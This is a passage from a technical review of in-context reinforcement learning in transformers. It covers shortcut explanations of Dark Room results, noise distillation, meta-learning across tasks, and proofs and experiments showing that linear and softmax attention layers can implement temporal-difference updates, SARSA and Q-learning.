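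In Dark Key-to-Door, each episode starts on a random square, so an agent can't just repeat its earlier moves. It could still remember the key's square and the door's, and visit them in order. The 6,561 tasks are all pairs of the same 81 squares. With nearly 2,000 tasks in training, each square would have held the key more than 20 times on average. Most test tasks were new combinations of familiar squares, and this slightly more complex shortcut explains the success.

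Watermaze demands more perceptually, because the agent has to recognise a place from the coloured walls and steer back to it. The platform can be anywhere, so the network can't memorise a list of goals, but Marks's rule doesn't need one because it takes the location from the context. He estimated from the published curves that the context held only one or two episodes, enough to remember where the platform was but not much more. Here too, "return to where the reward was" is sufficient once the network can navigate.

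None of these results rules out a sufficiently complex shortcut. However, a rule that tracks average payouts, explores after failures and stores the order of subgoals is itself a small learning algorithm. The disagreement is then mostly about how much a task can differ from the training tasks before the rule stops working.

### Improvement without a learner in the data

If algorithm distillation copies a learning algorithm, it should need records of an agent that learns. Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation*, made artificial records instead. For the dark rooms, they wrote a program that is given the goal's location and moves straight to it. They replaced each of its moves with a random one with probability ε, and gradually lowered ε from 1 to 0. The resulting record starts with random moves and ends with perfect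 play, as a learning history does. But the program never learned, because it had the goal's location from the start and the rewards had no effect on its moves.

The team trained a transformer on such records for 65 of the 81 goals in Dark Room, and it learned to find the other 16 in context. The method also worked in Dark Key-to-Door. In Watermaze, the team added noise to the behaviour of agents already trained with reinforcement learning.

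These records can't teach a network the update rule of a source algorithm, since no such algorithm produced them. A network can learn from them that the agent is heading for a fixed place, that past moves and rewards reveal that place, and that random moves become rarer with time. To predict the next move well, it has to infer the goal from the context and expect slightly fewer random moves than before. That is enough to produce in-context improvement. The same improvement after training on real learning histories is therefore weak evidence that the network has copied the algorithm behind them. The network may still have arrived at a reinforcement learning algorithm of its own, which the experiment can't rule out.

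Zisman's team then stopped lowering the noise early, so that even the best behaviour in the records was poor. In Dark Room, the best recorded policy averaged a return of 6.36, about 40% of what perfect play earns, and the transformer reached 14.08. In the other two environments, the best recorded policy earned half the optimal return. The transformer raised the return from 1.0 to 1.74 in Dark Key-to-Door and from 0.52 to 0.92 in Watermaze. A network that reproduced the recorded probabilities exactly, and sampled its moves from them, would have stayed at the level of the records. To do better, a network has to depart from those probabilities, for example by continuing the downward trend in noise or by favouring the most likely move, which filters out random ones.

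When the demonstrators in Dark Key-to-Door performed at 30% of the optimum, the transformer still outperformed its training data but struggled to find the door. At 15%, it learned only to collect the key. Zisman and colleagues suspect that the training data had too few examples of an agent reaching the door. A general learner would presumably keep searching after finding the key, whatever its training data contained, so this failure suggests that the network had learned behavior specific to keys and doors.

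The speed of improvement in the records also mattered. With the amount of data held constant, the transformer did best when the noise fell over about 2,000 episodes per task. When the noise fell over only 200 episodes, the records probably contained too little exploration, and when it fell over 4,000 or 10,000, the improvement was too slow to show within one context. We would expect this if the network learns from a visible trend in behaviour.

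### From recognising tasks to learning them

Marks said he would change his mind if an agent trained on Dark Room learned, in context, to do something like collecting keys and unlocking boxes. He would take this as strong evidence that the network had learned a reasonably general reinforcement learning algorithm. Learning to reach a goal that had only been moved to a new square would not count as such evidence.

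In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) studied when transformers acquire this kind of generality. They used image classification, where the context contains correct labels instead of rewards. Starting from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they generated up to millions of tasks by scrambling the images with a random linear transformation and shuffling the labels. Knowing what a 7 looks like doesn't help in these tasks, so the network has to learn from the labelled examples in its context.

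Kirsch's doctoral thesis, *Automating AI Research* (2025), describes three phases. With few training tasks, the transformer memorised them and gained nothing from the examples in its context. With more tasks, it improved as it saw more examples, but only on tasks it had trained on, because it had learned to recognise which one it was facing. With at least 8,192 tasks and a large enough model, it also learned new tasks, including ones built from other kinds of images. That threshold is specific to this experiment and may be quite different in reinforcement learning. Marks's rule would fall between the last two phases, since it works for a new goal square but not for a new kind of task.

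The table shows how accurately three learners classified the 100th image after 99 labelled examples. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. The transformer and the LSTM, a recurrent network, had trained only on scrambled digits. The third learner used stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each example.

| Test images | Transformer | LSTM | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
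| MNIST (digits) | 73.7 | 25.4 | 70.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 62.2 | 28.1 | 50.8 |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 53.4 | 18.1 | 37.9 |
| CIFAR10 (colour photographs) | 19.4 | 12.1 | 14.8 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 14.6 | 11.1 | 10.2 |

The transformer trained on digits did as well on clothing as one trained on clothing. Kirsch found that how much information a network can carry forward from its context predicted success better than its number of weights, which may explain the LSTM's poor results. These experiments show that a transformer can acquire a learning procedure that works beyond its training data, at least when it is given the right answers.

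### New bodies and new tasks

*Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents* (2023) applied the same idea to reinforcement learning. The training histories recorded PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learning to control Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. The researchers passed the observations and actions through random linear transformations, so the same input or output could mean something different in each training task. The network couldn't memorise how to walk and had to use its context to find out what its actions did.

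They then tested the network on Reacher (a robot arm that moves its tip to a target), HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner) and Cartpole (a cart that balances a pole). It improved in context on all three. Kirsch reports that it tended to learn in fewer steps than PPO but levelled off at a much lower level of performance.

A network trained without scrambling on an Ant rewarded for moving in one direction didn't learn in context to move in the other. A network trained on both directions, also without scrambling, could adapt to either, but in some runs it settled on the wrong one. Kirsch suspects that in those runs its later actions depended on the states it had seen in training and no longer on the rewards. A learner that only recognises familiar tasks would be expected to fail in this way.

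Balancing a pole is clearly a different task from controlling the four-legged robot used in training, so the scrambled version comes close to passing Marks's test. But its low final scores make it unclear how general the learned procedure is, because a crude method, such as repeating actions that preceded higher rewards, could also produce quick gains and an early plateau.

Other researchers have used larger collections of tasks. In *Vintix*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2025) trained a 300-million-parameter transformer on noise-distilled histories from 87 tasks in four domains, mostly simulated robotics. Starting with an empty context, it performed nearly as well as its demonstrators on robots with unfamiliar gravity or viscosity, although it needed more episodes than on its training tasks. In simulated industrial control, it also coped with settings of 80 to 100 after training on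 0 to 75. It occasionally succeeded on new manipulation tasks for a robot arm or a pair of robot hands, but the team concluded that it could not yet handle significantly new tasks.

Its successor, *Vintix II*, used 209 training tasks in ten domains and held back another 46 for testing. On a scale where random play scores 0% and the demonstrator 100%, it reached 102% on held-out driving tasks and between 78% and 100% in three domains that involve energy management and other control problems. For these scores, its context contained demonstrations of the new task. Starting with an empty context, it did about as well in eight of the ten domains but worse on the robot arm and the robot hands, where its predecessor had also done poorly.

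High scores on held-out tasks don't prove that the agent learned those tasks in context. Increasing the demonstrations from 500 steps to as many as 4,000 made little difference in seven of the ten domains. The agent may have identified the task within the first 500 steps, or it may have learned a policy during training that suits most tasks in the domain. On training tasks in four domains, its performance was already close to the demonstrator's in the first episode. The agent needs separate input and output networks for each type of sensor and action, so it can't transfer to an entirely new domain. Weak exploration is another reported limitation.

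Perhaps the best evidence that a learner has passed Marks's test comes from language models. After Lin and colleagues trained a model on five games, it did far better than the untrained model in Mastermind, a game that was new to it. But the model could read a description of the task and draw on broad knowledge, whereas Marks had in mind an agent that has to discover what to do from rewards.

In *One for All*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation for when transfer should work. They study only policy evaluation. In their account, attention measures how similar two states are, and the network uses prediction errors at states in the context to correct its estimates for similar states. The same weights can serve several domains if this measure of similarity suits the value functions in all of them. When the team applied one fixed set of weights to several types of simulated robot-arm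 task, the temporal-difference (TD) loss, which measures the remaining TD errors, converged. They also tested whether a model trained on one type of task worked on others, and they relate success or failure to how well the measure of similarity fits the new task. Abrupt jumps in value also cause failure. The experiment doesn't meet Marks's condition, because the network doesn't choose actions, but it gives an example of a fixed computation that can evaluate unfamiliar tasks without first matching them to a task from training.

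## How transformer layers can compute temporal-difference updates

A network with fixed weights could estimate values in unfamiliar tasks if each of its layers performed one step of TD learning on the transitions in its context. Wang and colleagues (2024) constructed weights that do this and proved that they work. They drew on an earlier proof that linear attention layers can perform gradient descent on a regression problem whose examples are in the prompt. They had to adapt the argument because TD is not gradient descent.

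The network in the proof only evaluates a fixed policy. It takes a record of transitions under that policy and estimates the value of one chosen state.

### The prompt and the layer

Suppose the record contains n transitions and each state has d features. Transition j starts in a state with features xⱼ, yields reward Rⱼ, and ends in a state with features x′ⱼ. The prompt is a matrix Z with one column for each transition and a last column for the query, the state whose value the network has to estimate.

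| Rows | Transition 1 | Transition 2 | … | Transition n | Query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current features (d rows) | x₁ | x₂ | … | xₙ | x_q |
| Discounted next features (d rows) | γx′₁ | γx′₂ | … | γx′ₙ | 0 |
| Reward (1 row) | R₁ | R₂ | … | Rₙ | 0 |

Linear attention leaves out the softmax, so the raw scores serve as the attention weights and can be negative. One layer computes

Z ← Z + (1/n) P Z M (ZᵀQZ)

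The matrix Q combines the usual query and key matrices. The entry of ZᵀQZ in row i and column j is column j's attention score for column i. P determines what each column contributes and where the layer writes it. M is a fixed mask that prevents the query column from influencing the others. It is an identity matrix with its last diagonal entry set to zero.

In Wang's construction, P has a 1 in its bottom-right corner and zeros everywhere else. Q has only two nonzero blocks:

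| Q | Current features | Discounted next features | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current features | −Cᵀ | Cᵀ | 0 |
| Discounted next features | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward | 0 | 0 | 0 |

C can be any d-by-d matrix. The simplest choice is the identity matrix times a step size α.

With this P, a layer reads the numbers in the bottom row and changes only that row, so the features stay the same from the first layer to the last. Multiplying out ZᵀQZ shows that transition j gives transition i the score (Cxᵢ)·(γx′ⱼ − xⱼ). The query column has no next state, so its score for transition i is −(Cxᵢ)·x_q. If yⱼ is the bottom entry of column j, the layer therefore computes

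yⱼ ← yⱼ + (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ (Cxᵢ)·(γx′ⱼ − xⱼ)

### Why a layer is a TD step

Theorem 1 states that after l layers the bottom cell of the query column contains −w_l·x_q, where w₀ = 0 and

w_{l+1} = w_l + (1/n) C Σⱼ [Rⱼ + γ w_l·x′ⱼ − w_l·xⱼ] xⱼ

This is a batch version of the TD(0) update, with C in place of the step size. It averages the corrections from all n transitions before changing the weights. Each layer repeats this over the same transitions, whereas ordinary TD(0) uses each transition once, when it happens.

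The proof relies on the fact that the bottom cell of every context column always contains the TD error of its transition. This is true at the start because w₀ = 0 makes all the value estimates zero, so the TD error equals the reward, which is already in the cell.

Suppose that when the data enter some layer, the cell yⱼ of each transition j contains that transition's TD error under the current weights w. Then (1/n) Σᵢ yᵢ Cxᵢ equals Δw, the change that the TD step makes to w. The layer adds Δw·(γx′ⱼ − xⱼ) to yⱼ. Since the TD error is Rⱼ + w·(γx′ⱼ − xⱼ), changing the weights by Δw changes the error by the amount the layer added. The cell now contains the TD error under the new weights, and the next layer can repeat the step.

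The query cell starts at zero and each layer adds −Δw·x_q to it, so it always contains the negative of the current value estimate. The output is this number with its sign reversed.

The weight vector w appears only in the proof. The network's activations contain only the quantities that follow from w, which are one TD error per past transition and one value estimate. If a trained transformer worked this way, researchers would find a TD error at every transition in the context but no stored table of values.

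### A worked example

In an example with two states, γ = 0.5 and C equal to the identity, A has the one-hot feature vector (1, 0) and B has (0, 1). The agent starts in A, receives a reward of 0, moves to B, receives a reward of 1 and returns to A. The query is A.

| Row | A to B | B to A | Query (A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current state is A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Current state is B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Next state is A, discounted | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
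| Next state is B, discounted | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward, later the TD error | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The top four rows determine the scores. For the A to B column, the score is −1 for itself and 0.5 for B to A. For the B to A column, it is 0.5 for A to B and −1 for itself. For the query, it is −1 for A to B and 0 for B to A.

In the first layer, the cell for A to B rises by ½ × (−1 × 0 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.25. The cell for B to A changes by ½ × (0.5 × 0 − 1 × 1) = −0.5, from 1 to 0.5. The query cell changes by ½ × (−1 × 0 + 0 × 1) = 0. Later layers repeat the calculation with the new bottom row and the same scores.

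| After layer | TD error, A to B | TD error, B to A | Query cell | Weights (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the prompt) | 0 | 1 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | (0, 0.5) |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.3125 | −0.125 | (0.125, 0.75) |
| 3 | 0.203 | 0.219 | −0.25 | (0.25, 0.906) |

With one-hot features, the weights are the value estimates. They approach 2/3 for A and 4/3 for B. Both TD errors are zero only at these values, because A's value must be half of B's and B's value must be 1 plus half of A's.

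These limits are correct for a process that alternates between A and B forever, which is all the context shows. If A actually led back to itself half the time, detecting this would require a longer record rather than more layers.

### Credit moves back one transition per layer

The estimate for A stays at zero through the first layer, because the reward comes on leaving B and a TD step moves credit back by only one transition. In a longer chain with one-hot features, the estimate for a state k transitions before the rewarded one would stay at zero for k layers. Each layer performs one update, so the network's depth limits both the number of updates and how far back a reward can affect estimates.

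In *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025) proved that the estimate converges to the true value as the number of layers goes to infinity. Their prompt has one column for each state and contains the true transition probabilities, so it has no sampling error. Each layer multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ. After 15 layers, up to 21% of the initial error can remain with γ = 0.9, and up to 86% with γ = 0.99. In the 2024 work, Wang and colleagues tested a hand-built 15-layer transformer on 300 random tasks with different states, rewards and policies. They used the same weights for every task, and the average error fell as the context got longer.

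This limit matters for Dark Room, where a goal in the corner is eight moves from the agent's starting square in the centre, because the transformer that Laskin's team trained had four layers. If it had run this construction with one-hot features for the squares, a reward in the corner could not have affected its estimate for the starting square within one forward pass. Its good performance therefore counts against the simplest version of the TD account, but not against versions in which states have overlapping features, because updating the estimate for one state then changes the estimates for others. If the features were the agent's coordinates, for example, a reward in one corner would immediately raise the estimates for nearby squares too.

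A network can also perform more updates by generating more tokens. In *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought*, Xie, Chandra and colleagues (2026) construct a single layer of linear attention that outputs the updated weight vector w. A program appends this vector to the prompt as a new column and runs the layer again, so generating k columns performs k TD steps on the same record. This is a simple model of chain of thought, the intermediate text that a language model writes before it answers. Unlike in the deep version, w appears in the activations. The team proved that each generated step shrinks the error by a constant factor until it reaches a floor that depends on the context length. After that, more steps only fit the sampled transitions more closely.

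### Other algorithms from small changes

Small changes to the same layer produce other ways of evaluating a policy. The residual gradient method, which also corrects the estimate for the next state, needs only two more blocks in Q:

| Q for residual gradient | Current features | Discounted next features | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current features | −Cᵀ | Cᵀ | 0 |
| Discounted next features | Cᵀ | −Cᵀ | 0 |
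| Reward | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The score that transition j gives to transition i becomes (C(xᵢ − γx′ᵢ))·(γx′ⱼ − xⱼ). Each TD error adjusts the weights in the direction xᵢ − γx′ᵢ instead of xᵢ, as residual gradient requires. In the example, the weights after the first layer are (−0.25, 0.5). The reward on leaving B raises B's value as before, but it also lowers A's value below zero, away from its limit of 2/3. After the second layer, the weights are (−0.094, 0.563), compared with (0.125, 0.75) for TD. Both methods have the same limit here, but residual gradient is further from it after two layers.

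TD(λ) is a family of methods in which each TD error also corrects states visited earlier, with a weight that falls by a constant factor for every step back. Setting λ to 0 gives TD(0), and 1 gives the Monte Carlo method. Wang and colleagues keep P and Q and change only the mask. The new mask keeps the ones on the diagonal and adds λ just below it, λ² below that, and so on. The error of transition i then reaches the features of all earlier transitions. With λ = 0.5, the first layer in the example gives (0.25, 0.5), so A gets credit one layer sooner than under TD(0).

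In the published construction, the weight on earlier states is multiplied by λ at each step, whereas the standard algorithm multiplies it by γλ. Using powers of γλ in the mask would produce the standard version. The mask is a fixed part of the architecture, so a network with the plain mask can't learn this version of TD(λ) by changing P and Q.

The last variant drops the discount and measures rewards against their average, which suits tasks that never end. Average-reward TD replaces the TD error with R − r̄ + w·x′ − w·x, where r̄ is the average reward so far. The network now has to keep track of two estimates, r̄ and w, and the construction uses two additions to do so:

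- The prompt gets an extra row of zeros, which serves as working memory.
- Each layer gets a second attention head, a parallel copy of the attention operation.

One head reads the reward row through a mask that subtracts the running average. In the example, the rewards are 0 and 1 and their running averages are 0 and 0.5, so the head outputs 0 and 0.5. The other head reads the memory row, which contains the part of each error that depends on w. The layer adds the two heads' outputs and writes the sum into the memory row, leaving the rewards unchanged for the next layer.

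Other researchers have removed some of the simplifications. Xie and colleagues have a version for ordinary softmax attention. Other constructions choose actions as well as evaluating them. *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control* (2026) gives one for a soft form of Q-learning, and *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) covers two further control algorithms.

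### How much context the computation needs

Wang's prompt has a column for every transition, so it grows with the length of the record, and much of it is redundant. If the agent in the example went back and forth between A and B for a thousand steps, the prompt would have a thousand columns but no more information than it has with two.

In *Provable Transformer Context Compression for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Mo and colleagues (2026) worked out the minimum number of columns a compressed context needs to reproduce each of the first L TD steps for every state, not only the final estimate.

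Their analysis starts with one-hot states and averages each state's correction over the visits to that state. Let r be the list of average rewards observed on leaving each state, and T the table of observed transition frequencies. With a step size of 1, a TD step replaces the values v with r + γTv. Starting from zero, L steps give

v_L = r + γTr + (γT)²r + … + (γT)^(L−1) r

The first term is the immediate reward, the second is the reward one transition later, and so on. The TD steps use only this list of L vectors from the record, and some of the vectors may be linear combinations of others. The set of all linear combinations of the vectors is called a Krylov space, a standard tool in numerical linear algebra. Its dimension, the number of linearly independent vectors in the list, is the smallest number of context columns that can reproduce all L steps exactly.

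Fewer columns can't work if, as Zhao et al. assume, the network reads out its value estimates through the same linear map at every step. With m columns, the map's outputs lie in a space of at most m dimensions. Each term in the sum is the difference between two successive value estimates, so all the terms must lie in that space too.

To show that this number is also enough, the team built a fixed attention network that finds the columns itself. It starts with r, multiplies it by γT, subtracts what the earlier columns already cover, and keeps the remainder as a new column. It stops when nothing remains or it has covered all L terms.

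In the two-state example, r is (0, 1) and γTr is (0.5, 0). These vectors are linearly independent, so the task needs two columns however long the record is. If both states gave a reward of 1, the vectors would be (1, 1), (0.5, 0.5), (0.25, 0.25) and so on. They all point in the same direction, so one column would be enough.

The number of columns cannot exceed the number of states or the number of steps. The team proved a similar result for Wang's update with general features, where the limit is the number of features. The threshold is also sharp in practice. On 100 tasks with 24 states and a Krylov dimension of 12, the average error relative to the size of the rewards fell from 0.86 with 11 columns to about 10⁻¹⁶, which is rounding error, with 12.

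Most realistic records allow no exact saving, because sampling noise makes all the vectors slightly independent. The paper's main figure, a saving of 88.7%, is for an approximate context in one task with 200 states, where the agent can jump from each state to many others. The exact dimension in that task was the full 200. A context with an error of at most 0.01 over 300 TD steps took 15.7 KiB (about nine columns), while a compact table of the observed rewards and transition frequencies took 139.0 KiB. That error is negligible here because the limited sample had already put the TD estimates off by 0.22.

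This result doesn't carry over to every task. In a grid world with 126 cells, where each cell leads to only a few others, the compressed context took 38.5 KiB and the plain table took 5.7 KiB. The savings also apply only to storing the compressed context. Building it takes far more memory than storing it.

With too few columns for an exact copy, the best possible error depends on the discount. For γ = 0.99, rewards about 100 steps ahead still matter. Doubling the number of columns roughly halves the guaranteed error when there are fewer than 100, and beyond that the error falls exponentially as columns are added. A simple scheme achieves this rate, up to a constant factor, by storing the value estimates at selected steps and reusing the latest one in between.

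Zhao and colleagues also found that a network can avoid the depth limit if it needs only the last of the L steps. The sum of the first eight terms equals the sum of the first four plus (γT)⁴ times that same sum. A layer that squares the matrix can therefore double the number of completed TD steps. Once the network has built the compressed context, 11 layers are enough for 1,000 steps. This network computes the same values as TD without keeping a TD error for each transition, so its output would match that of Wang's construction, but its activations would look quite different.

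### What a construction proves

Theorem 1 proves that suitable weights exist, but not that any trained model has them. Nearly the same layer can run TD(0), residual gradient, TD(λ) or average-reward TD, so showing that a transformer can run one of them is no evidence that it does. Licong Lin and two co-authors had earlier constructed transformers that run several other algorithms, including posterior sampling for bandits. Wang, Chandra and Zhang object that those weights are overly complicated and that nobody has shown that training can find them. The weights in Theorem 1 are much simpler, which makes it more plausible that training could find them, though the theorem does not prove this.

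The prompt is also partly preprocessed. Each column contains a state and its successor, with the successor's features already multiplied by γ, and the query is kept separate from the record. An agent like the one in Dark Room receives observations, actions and rewards as separate tokens, so it would first have to use some of its layers to assemble the transitions.

Accurate value estimates would not show which update rule a transformer uses either. Zhao and colleagues point out that TD with a smaller step size ends at the same values, provided that it converges. A single layer gives even less information, because the TD errors in the prompt are then just the rewards, and the layer only adds up features weighted by reward. Wang and colleagues show that a single layer can do this even if the block of Q that handles next states is zero, in which case the layer doesn't use one estimate to correct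 another.

The construction is useful mainly because researchers can look for its features in trained transformers: a particular pattern of signs in Q, a TD error at each past transition, and credit that moves back one transition per layer. Wang's team compared trained transformers with the first of these. For context compression, the evidence so far suggests that training falls short of what is possible. Zhao and colleagues trained standard transformers to compress the TD steps into a few columns. Even with 24 columns, the transformers' errors stayed between about 0.5 and 0.63, while two hand-built methods reached 0.10 and 0.03 on the same tasks. The hand-built encoder relies on an exact division step that standard transformers lack, so the failure may be due to the architecture as well as the training.

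## Whether training produces temporal-difference learning

Wang and colleagues also tested whether a transformer learns the weights of Theorem 1 when it is trained only to estimate values accurately. Transformers with two to four layers of linear attention consistently did, as long as the training tasks varied enough, but single-layer ones learned simpler weights. Nobody has proved that training must produce the Theorem 1 weights. Later work extends the result to softmax attention and to choosing actions, though the experiments on choosing actions mostly train the network to copy the updates of a known algorithm.

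### Training on random chains

The tasks were variations on Boyan's chain, a standard test problem in which the agent moves one or two states at a time along a line. Wang's team kept this structure but drew new starting probabilities, transition probabilities, rewards and state features for each task. Each task is a Markov reward process, in which the agent has no actions to choose because the policy is already fixed.

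The team trained the transformer with a method they call multi-task TD. For each process, they generate a run of states and rewards and slide a window along it. The transitions in the window form the context, and a state that comes shortly afterwards is the query. If θ stands for the transformer's weights, TF(Z) for its estimate from the prompt Z, and Z′ for the prompt one step later, the update is

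θ ← θ + α [R + γ TF(Z′) − TF(Z)] ∇TF(Z)

The last factor is the gradient, the direction in weight space that raises the estimate fastest. The full update is ordinary semi-gradient TD, so the outer loop uses TD by design. The update does not specify how the transformer should compute its estimates, and the experiment tests whether TD also appears in the inner loop.

In the main experiment, the transformer had three layers that shared P and Q, and each state had four features. P and Q were therefore nine-by-nine matrices, and training could change all 162 of their entries. The team trained the transformer on 4,000 reward processes and repeated the experiment with 30 random seeds.

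The bottom-right entry of P grew while the others stayed close to zero on average, as in the construction. The next table compares the learned Q with the constructions for TD and for residual gradient, which also corrects the next state's estimate. Each number is the sum of the diagonal entries of one four-by-four block, with C equal to the identity matrix.

| Block of Q (row, column) | TD | Residual gradient | After training |
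|---|---|---|---|
| Current features, current features | −4 | −4 | near −4 |
| Current features, next features | 4 | 4 | near 4 |
| Next features, current features | 0 | 4 | near 0 |
| Next features, next features | 0 | −4 | near 0 |

The match is exact only up to a scaling factor. A layer multiplies the effects of P and Q, so doubling one and halving the other leaves the network's output unchanged, and so does reversing the signs of both. The team therefore rescaled the matrices before comparing them.

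The same architecture can also run residual gradient, so training could have produced that method instead. Wang's team point out that TD usually works better in practice. A more specific explanation is that the training loss for a three-layer network depends on its estimates after three updates, which favours whichever method approaches the correct values fastest. In the two-state example from the previous section, TD was much closer to the correct values after two layers than residual gradient was.

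The team found TD again in models with two and four layers, with separate weights in each layer, and with other training settings. They reached the same conclusion for softmax attention and for tasks based on CartPole, the pole-balancing problem. However, no TD construction yet existed for softmax attention to compare the learned weights with.

### When TD does not appear

Single-layer transformers learned the simpler weights, in which the block of Q that handles next states is zero. These weights are enough for a single update that starts from value estimates of zero. Training seems to produce bootstrapping only when bootstrapping improves the estimates.

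The team also did not observe TD when the tasks were too easy, with every task sharing the same starting and transition probabilities, or the same features. They don't explain why, but memorisation is a likely reason. When the transitions never change, the weights can store how often each state leads to each other state, and the network only has to combine these with the rewards in its context. Kirsch saw something similar in image classification, where transformers memorised their tasks until there were too many to memorise.

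### An invariant set and a global minimizer

Wang's team offer a partial explanation of why these weights appear. They study a one-layer transformer and replace the noisy training updates with their average over all tasks and samples. They assume that the features are independent of the rewards and transitions, and that reordering the features or flipping their signs leaves their distribution unchanged. Features drawn uniformly from −1 to 1 satisfy the second assumption.

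The theorem concerns an invariant set of weights. If the weights are in this set, averaged training keeps them there. In this set, the bottom-right entry of P can have any value η, and Q has c times the identity in its top-left block and c′ times the identity in the block below it. All other entries of P and Q are zero.

With c′ = 0, the network performs one TD step. Multiplying out the layer shows that if c′ isn't zero, each reward also affects the estimate for the state the agent entered, and if c′ = −c, the network performs one step of residual gradient. The set also includes the network that outputs zero for every state. The theorem therefore can't explain why training favours TD over residual gradient, and it doesn't show that training reaches the set at all.

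Wang, Chandra and Zhang went further in a proof presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, which covers deep networks. TD training isn't gradient descent on an error, so it has no obvious loss to minimise. They use the size of the average weight update instead:

J(θ) = ‖E[δ ∇TF(Z)]‖

In this formula, δ is the TD error of the transformer's own estimates, and E is the average over tasks and states. J is zero when the average update doesn't change the weights. The team proved that J at the TD weights approaches zero as the number of layers goes to infinity. Since J can't be negative, the TD weights globally minimize J in that limit.

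The proof bounds the expected TD error after L layers of in-context TD by γ^L times the largest reward. The gradient grows with depth because every layer uses the same weights, but only about as fast as L². The product of the two goes to zero as L increases because γ^L eventually shrinks faster than L² grows, but this can take many layers. With γ = 0.9, L²γ^L is about 38 at 30 layers, the depth the team trained, and 0.27 at 100 layers. The actual loss may be much smaller than this bound, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

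The TD weights are also only one of the possible global minimizers, because any network with exact value estimates would have an expected TD error of zero, however it computed them. The theorem does not show that training from random weights reaches any minimizer. Its proof also fixes many entries of P and Q in advance and assumes that the prompt contains the true transition probabilities.

Xie, Chandra and colleagues removed the last of these assumptions for their chain-of-thought version. Their minimizer theorem works with sampled records, but it assumes that all the records come from a single reward process and still holds most of the weights fixed. In their experiment, every weight was free to change. They trained on 5,000 random Boyan's chains with 16 generated steps each, and over ten seeds only the weight blocks used in their construction grew.

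### Softmax attention

The linear construction relies on negative attention scores to subtract one state's value from another's. Softmax weights are always positive, so the subtraction has to happen elsewhere. In the construction of Xie, Chen and colleagues, each column stores two running estimates, one for its own state and a discounted one for the next state. The value matrix multiplies the reward, the next state's estimate and the current state's estimate by 1, 1 and −1, which gives the TD error δ. Attention then averages the errors of transitions that started in similar states:

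v(s) ← v(s) + α Σₖ K(Sₖ, s) δₖ

K is the attention weight, which increases as the features of Sₖ become more similar to those of s. The team calls this algorithm weighted softmax TD. Its activations contain a value estimate for every state in the context, while the linear construction keeps only the TD errors and the answer to the query.

In the two-state example, with a step size of 1 and one-hot features, each state's attention is about 73% on itself and 27% on the other state. The first layer gives B a value of 0.73 and A a value of 0.27, whereas the linear layer left A at zero. After the second layer, the estimates are 1.05 for B and 0.45 for A, approaching the correct values of 4/3 and 2/3.

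The team proved that the error shrinks with depth if each state gives more than (1 + γ)/2 of its attention to earlier visits to the same state. This condition is strict. When γ = 0.9, the share must exceed 95%, so updates at one state barely affect the estimates for others and the algorithm is close to tabular TD. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the two-state example falls just short of the required 75% and still converges.

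Xie, Chen and colleagues also prove a minimizer theorem, which takes the context length to infinity first and then the depth. Their bound on the loss contains the term L(2 + γ)^(2L)/n, where L is the number of layers and n is the context length. With 15 layers and γ = 0.9, this term falls below 1 only when the context has more than 10¹⁵ transitions, so the theorem describes a limit far from any real network.

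The experiment is more informative. The team trained a three-layer softmax network on 3,000 random chains with five seeds, fixing only the weights that could have overwritten the features or rewards. The network learned to attend mainly to matching states. It learned the TD error's pattern of signs (plus, plus, minus) only after this attention had become fairly concentrated, which makes sense because a TD error is of little use until the network can tell which state it belongs to. However, the published matrices come from the point in training where they matched the construction best, so they show that training passes close to the TD weights but not that it stays there.

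### From estimating values to choosing actions

Research on control began with training transformers to imitate other algorithms. In 2023 Licong Lin, Yu Bai and Song Mei constructed transformers that run LinUCB and Thompson sampling, two bandit algorithms, and UCB-VI, which explores an unknown Markov decision process. They also proved that a network trained to imitate an algorithm's recorded choices behaves like that algorithm. This result is less surprising than the one on Boyan's chain, because the algorithm's choices were the training targets.

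*Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) gives much simpler constructions for two control methods, SARSA and actor-critic. SARSA is like Q-learning, but its update uses the value of the action the agent takes next instead of the highest value. Actor-critic methods keep a separate policy and use TD errors to adjust it. In both constructions, one layer of linear attention takes 20 transitions and the current parameters and outputs improved parameters. An ordinary program then uses the new parameters to choose actions, collects another 20 transitions and runs the layer again.

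Training minimised the squared distance between the network's new parameters and those that SARSA or actor-critic would have produced. Because the update rule is the training target, the experiment tests whether gradient descent can recover a known formula, not whether a network would discover it. The theorem about training is local. It shows that the weights converge exponentially fast to a correct solution if they start close enough to such a solution.

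In practice, the important weights reached a cosine similarity of 1.000 with the construction after 5,000 random tasks, although they started at small random values. On 100 new tasks, the trained networks closely followed the algorithms they had copied and came close to the best possible return. The SARSA network also found the shortest safe path in a cliff-walking task unlike its training tasks. Networks with a single softmax attention head did worse than the algorithms they were copying.

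Q-learning is harder because the network has to find the best next action before it can compute the TD error. *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control* (2026) uses two layers. The first uses softmax attention to average the values of the possible next actions, giving higher values more weight. The second applies the update with linear attention. A temperature τ controls how close the average is to the maximum. If two actions have values of 0.6 and 0.4, the average is about 0.55 with τ = 0.2 and 0.596 with τ = 0.05.

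Training again produces the correct update. At temperature τ = 0.2, with 46.4 million training tasks, the learned matrices had the predicted structure, and the network and Q-learning almost always ranked the same action highest. The update is much harder to learn at lower temperatures. Close to a solution, the worst-case number of training steps grows as 1/τ⁵, so halving the temperature multiplies it by 32. In experiments with a fixed training budget, the attention weights were smaller than predicted at low temperatures.

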